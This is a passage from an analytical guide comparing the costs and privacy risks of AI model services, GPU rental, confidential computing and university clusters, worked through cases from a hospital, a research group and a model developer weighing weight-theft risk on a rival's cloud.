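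With prompt caching, repeated text on Opus 5.5 costs a twentieth of the normal input price, but this saves money only on the instructions that every request shares, because the records are all different.

Some risk remains. Anthropic and its hosts have the technical ability to read the prompts, and zero retention doesn't cover flagged sessions. The insurer also has no evidence of where the model ran except Anthropic's own statement.

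### The same records in an EU hospital

The insurer's decision reverses for a European hospital whose contracts require storage and inference in the EU. US-only inference would cost the hospital the same $8,800 and process every record in the United States. Worldwide inference doesn't meet the requirement either, because it doesn't guarantee a location. Anthropic also stores the data only in the United States.

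The hospital's contract doesn't allow the transfer, even though GDPR might still allow it while the EU-US framework remains in force. The hospital can't satisfy the contract by changing a setting.

ChatGPT Enterprise offers European inference, but OpenAI defines Europe as the European Economic Area plus Switzerland, which is wider than the EU. Text extraction from uploaded files may also happen elsewhere. The hospital rejects it for both reasons.

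The hospital chooses Opus 5.5 on Amazon Bedrock with European routing. According to Anthropic, regional routing on Bedrock costs 10% more than worldwide routing, starting with the Claude 4.5 models. Prices at EUrouter, a reseller, are consistent with this: $3.30 and $16.50 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with $3 and $15. If the same premium applies to Opus 5.5, the hospital also pays about $8,800. AWS enables zero data retention by default for Claude Opus 5 (AWS, 2026), and the hospital should get written confirmation that it does the same for Opus 5.5. A French hospital would also need a certified health-data host.

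If the hospital also wanted only European staff to operate the service, it would have to give up Claude. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud has Amazon's Nova models, and *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, by Fröhlich and Söldner, reports that Amazon plans to add Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral AI and OpenAI. At EUrouter's price for Nova 2 Lite, the month's work would cost about $1,150, though the sovereign cloud may charge a different price. The hospital would have to repeat the accuracy test with Nova 2 Lite before choosing it on price.

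With either AWS service, the hospital remains exposed to US court orders, though zero retention leaves little to hand over.

### What GPUs cost to rent

The remaining cases depend on hardware prices, which have changed a lot. Nebius, a GPU cloud company, raised its on-demand rates on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, found H100 prices from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. AWS's rate in the table is for Capacity Blocks, which customers pay for in advance. The last column is for eight GPUs over 72 hours, or 576 GPU-hours.

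| Offer | Chip | Price per GPU-hour | 576 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, on demand | H100 | $4.50 | $2,592 |
| Nebius, on demand | H200 | $5.40 | $3,110 |
| Nebius, on demand | B200 | $8.50 | $4,896 |
| Nebius, on demand | B300 | $9.50 | $5,472 |
| AWS Capacity Blocks | H100 | $5.97 | $3,439 |
| Range across providers | H100 | $1.49 to $6.98 | $858 to $4,020 |

A cheaper chip may need more hours for the same job, so the H100 rows are not necessarily the best value. The largest cloud companies tend to charge more. IntuitionLabs puts their on-demand rates at $6.88 to $14.24 per GPU-hour. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $5.45 for the newest generation in November 2026, up from $2.12 in October 2024. That group includes the RTX 5090, a much smaller card than a B200.

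GPU rents fell in the first quarter of 2026 and then climbed. News reports disagree on the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's figures for the rise. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the increase since January at 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report, puts it at 143%, 111% and 54%. Some of the figures may measure prices against expected depreciation rather than January levels. Both reports have B200 rents more than doubling, so a budget from last winter is probably useless.

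### A research group with confidential interviews

The group wants to fine-tune an open-weight model on interview transcripts. It needs eight B200s for 72 hours. The group promised in its consent form that only the research team and named university staff can access the interviews.

University prices are hard to find. The one example here comes from SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report. A university charged 1.2 yuan an hour for an RTX 4090, while a commercial platform charged 1.92. SMM warns against comparing the two directly, because subsidies and cost structures differ. The table applies the same discount to the B200 only as a placeholder.

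Confidential mode adds 10% to 13% to training time, based on Asad and Grunseid's measurements. The table is based on the assumptions that the host charges its ordinary rate for a confidential machine and that set-up work costs $75 an hour.

| | University cluster | Ordinary rented GPUs | Confidential rented GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 72 hours | 72 hours | 79 to 81 hours |
| Computing | About $3,060 | $4,896 | $5,386 to $5,532 |
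| Set-up time | 8 hours, $600 | 8 hours, $600 | 40 hours, $3,000 |
| Total | About $3,660 | $5,496 | $8,386 to $8,532 |
| Who outside the group could read the interviews | The cluster's administrators | The host's privileged staff | Someone who tampers with the hardware |

The slowdown people worry about costs at most $636. Setting up the key service and attestation checks costs almost four times as much, and a group that has never done it may need more than a week.

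Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training overhead to encrypted traffic between GPUs. In their test of a model with 41 billion weights, each training step took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 without. If the group uses LoRA and fits a full copy of the model on each GPU, the GPUs exchange far less data, so its overhead should be lower. The group should also stay with 16-bit numbers, because the 8-bit format that Asad and Grunseid tried, which usually saves time, took 18 seconds per step under protection.

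The group rejects ordinary rented GPUs because the host's staff could read the transcripts, which the consent form rules out. Confidential GPUs would mostly solve that problem, but the participants agreed to let university staff have access, and it isn't obvious that they agreed to have their transcripts processed in an outside company's building. The cluster complies with the consent form and costs the least. The group asks for a machine with no other users during the run, encrypted storage, and the names of the administrators who could log in.

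The remaining risks are those administrators and the fine-tuned model, which may repeat passages from the interviews. The group therefore keeps the model's weights on the cluster and lets only the team query it.

If the interviews were about misconduct at the university itself, the group would do better to use confidential rented machines. The cluster's administrators work for the institution that the participants would be accusing, so strangers at a GPU company would be a smaller risk to the transcripts. The group would need a new consent form and another $5,000.

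### When renting a machine beats paying per token

After training, the model has to run somewhere. A few hours of use a week on the cluster cost very little, so this group has no difficult decision. A busier organisation that could use either its own copy of an open model or a paid service has to find the break-even point:

break-even output = (monthly rent + staff) ÷ (output price + input price × input tokens per output token).

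Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, an open model with 229 billion weights, on four B200 GPUs. With 32 requests at a time and prompts half as long as the answers, they got about 2,460 output tokens per second. The four GPUs reached 94% of the speed of eight, so renting eight for this load would waste money.

Four B200s at $8.50 an hour each cost $24,820 for a 730-hour month. Half the time of an engineer who costs a hypothetical $12,000 a month adds $6,000, for a total of $30,820.

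| Paid alternative | Price of a million output tokens and half a million input tokens | Break-even output per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $22.00 | 1.4 billion tokens |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $11.00 | 2.8 billion tokens |
| MiniMax M2.1 through EUrouter | $1.62 | 19 billion tokens |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.55 | 56 billion tokens |

At the measured speed, the four GPUs can produce about 6.5 billion tokens a month. They would cost less than Opus 5.5 once they were busy a little over a fifth of the time, if the open model did the job equally well. Even if they were always busy, they would cost more per token than MiniMax M2.1, an earlier version of the model they are running. On eight GPUs, raising the load from 32 to 128 simultaneous requests multiplied the speed by 2.3. If four GPUs gained as much, they could produce about 15 billion tokens a month, still short of the 19 billion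 needed to match MiniMax M2.1's price.

A service with many customers can keep its machines busy all day and probably doesn't pay on-demand rent for them. So cost is a poor reason to rent a whole machine for a standard open model. Privacy can be a good reason, and so can needing a fine-tuned model that no service offers.

People leave staff time out of this calculation. Excluding the engineer's cost lowers the break-even against Opus from 1.4 billion tokens to 1.1 billion. Having someone on duty around the clock takes just over four employees and raises it to about 3.4 billion, more than half of what the machine can produce at the measured speed.

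An organisation that needs the hardware all year should also get a price for buying it. IntuitionLabs cites a guide that prices an eight-GPU B200 server at $400,000 to $500,000. Renting eight B200s at Nebius's rate costs $49,640 a month, so the rent equals the purchase price after eight to ten months, not counting the buyer's costs for electricity, space and repairs.

### A leading developer and a rival's cloud

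A developer of a leading model is turning customers away because it has no spare computers. A large cloud company that also builds a competing model offers it capacity now.

When OpenAI's models became generally available on Bedrock, the price matched OpenAI's own, and usage counted towards customers' existing AWS spending commitments, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). A customer with a large unspent commitment therefore has little reason to open an account elsewhere.

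The developer's invented figures are as follows:

- The cloud would bring in $200 million a year from customers who wouldn't otherwise buy. The host keeps $40 million of that and computing costs $100 million, which leaves $60 million.
- Theft of the weights by the host would cost the developer $2 billion.
- With good access controls, the chance of such a theft is 1% a year. Confidential computing halves it.

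The 1% and the halving are both guesses. The 1% is roughly what Habryka's guesses in the ASL-3 dispute imply for a single cloud company, so it is no more certain than those guesses.

The developer can also sell through the rival's billing system without handing over the weights. Anthropic does something close to this with Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates while AWS handles the billing. The fictional developer expects half of the new customers to accept this arrangement, and it would need computers elsewhere to serve them.

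| Option | Profit before theft risk | Expected loss from theft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sell through the rival's bill, run elsewhere | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |
| Host with access controls | $60 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| Host with well-tuned confidential computing | $57 million | $10 million | $47 million |
| Host with untuned confidential computing | $6 million | $10 million | −$4 million |

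The last two rows differ only in software. A 3% loss of speed means buying about 3% more computing, which costs $3 million. A 35% loss of speed means buying 54% more, which takes nearly all of the profit. The developer should therefore run its own model in confidential mode for a few weeks before signing.

The loss depends partly on how engineers divide a model among GPUs. Asad and Grunseid split a model's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, across two GPUs. The loss grew from 9% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. With a larger model whose GPUs each handled attention on their own, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. Some large services process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another. Confidential mode blocks the direct network transfers that such designs normally use, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure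 the resulting loss.

Refusing is the safest option, but the developer would lose both the computing capacity and the sales. It could look for a host that builds no models, but if that host charged 60% more for the same computing and selling still cost $40 million, the developer would make no profit. A quote that high is plausible, since B200 rents have more than doubled in a year.

Access controls alone would bring in a respectable profit, but they do little about an executive who can direct both the administrators and the people who approve their requests. The developer also has to read the host's promises closely. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7 is now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) promises that operators at AWS and Anthropic can't see customers' prompts and responses. That promise doesn't cover the weights, for which a model owner needs a similar commitment.

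The developer chooses confidential computing, using chips with built-in protection and keeping the key service outside the host's cloud. This costs $3 million a year more than access controls alone, so it pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by about 0.15 percentage points. The host's management still controls the building and could order its staff to tamper with the machines. The host will also see how fast the developer's business is growing.

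The decision reverses if the model is valuable enough. Suppose the developer wanted to serve a newer model that could do much of the work of AI research, and that losing it would cost $20 billion. The expected loss with confidential computing would rise to $100 million, far above the $57 million profit. Even a 0.3% yearly chance of theft would cancel the profit, and nobody has the data to show that a host's risk is lower than that. The developer should then keep the newer model off the rival's machines, bill customers through the rival where they accept that, and serve only as many customers as its own computers can handle.
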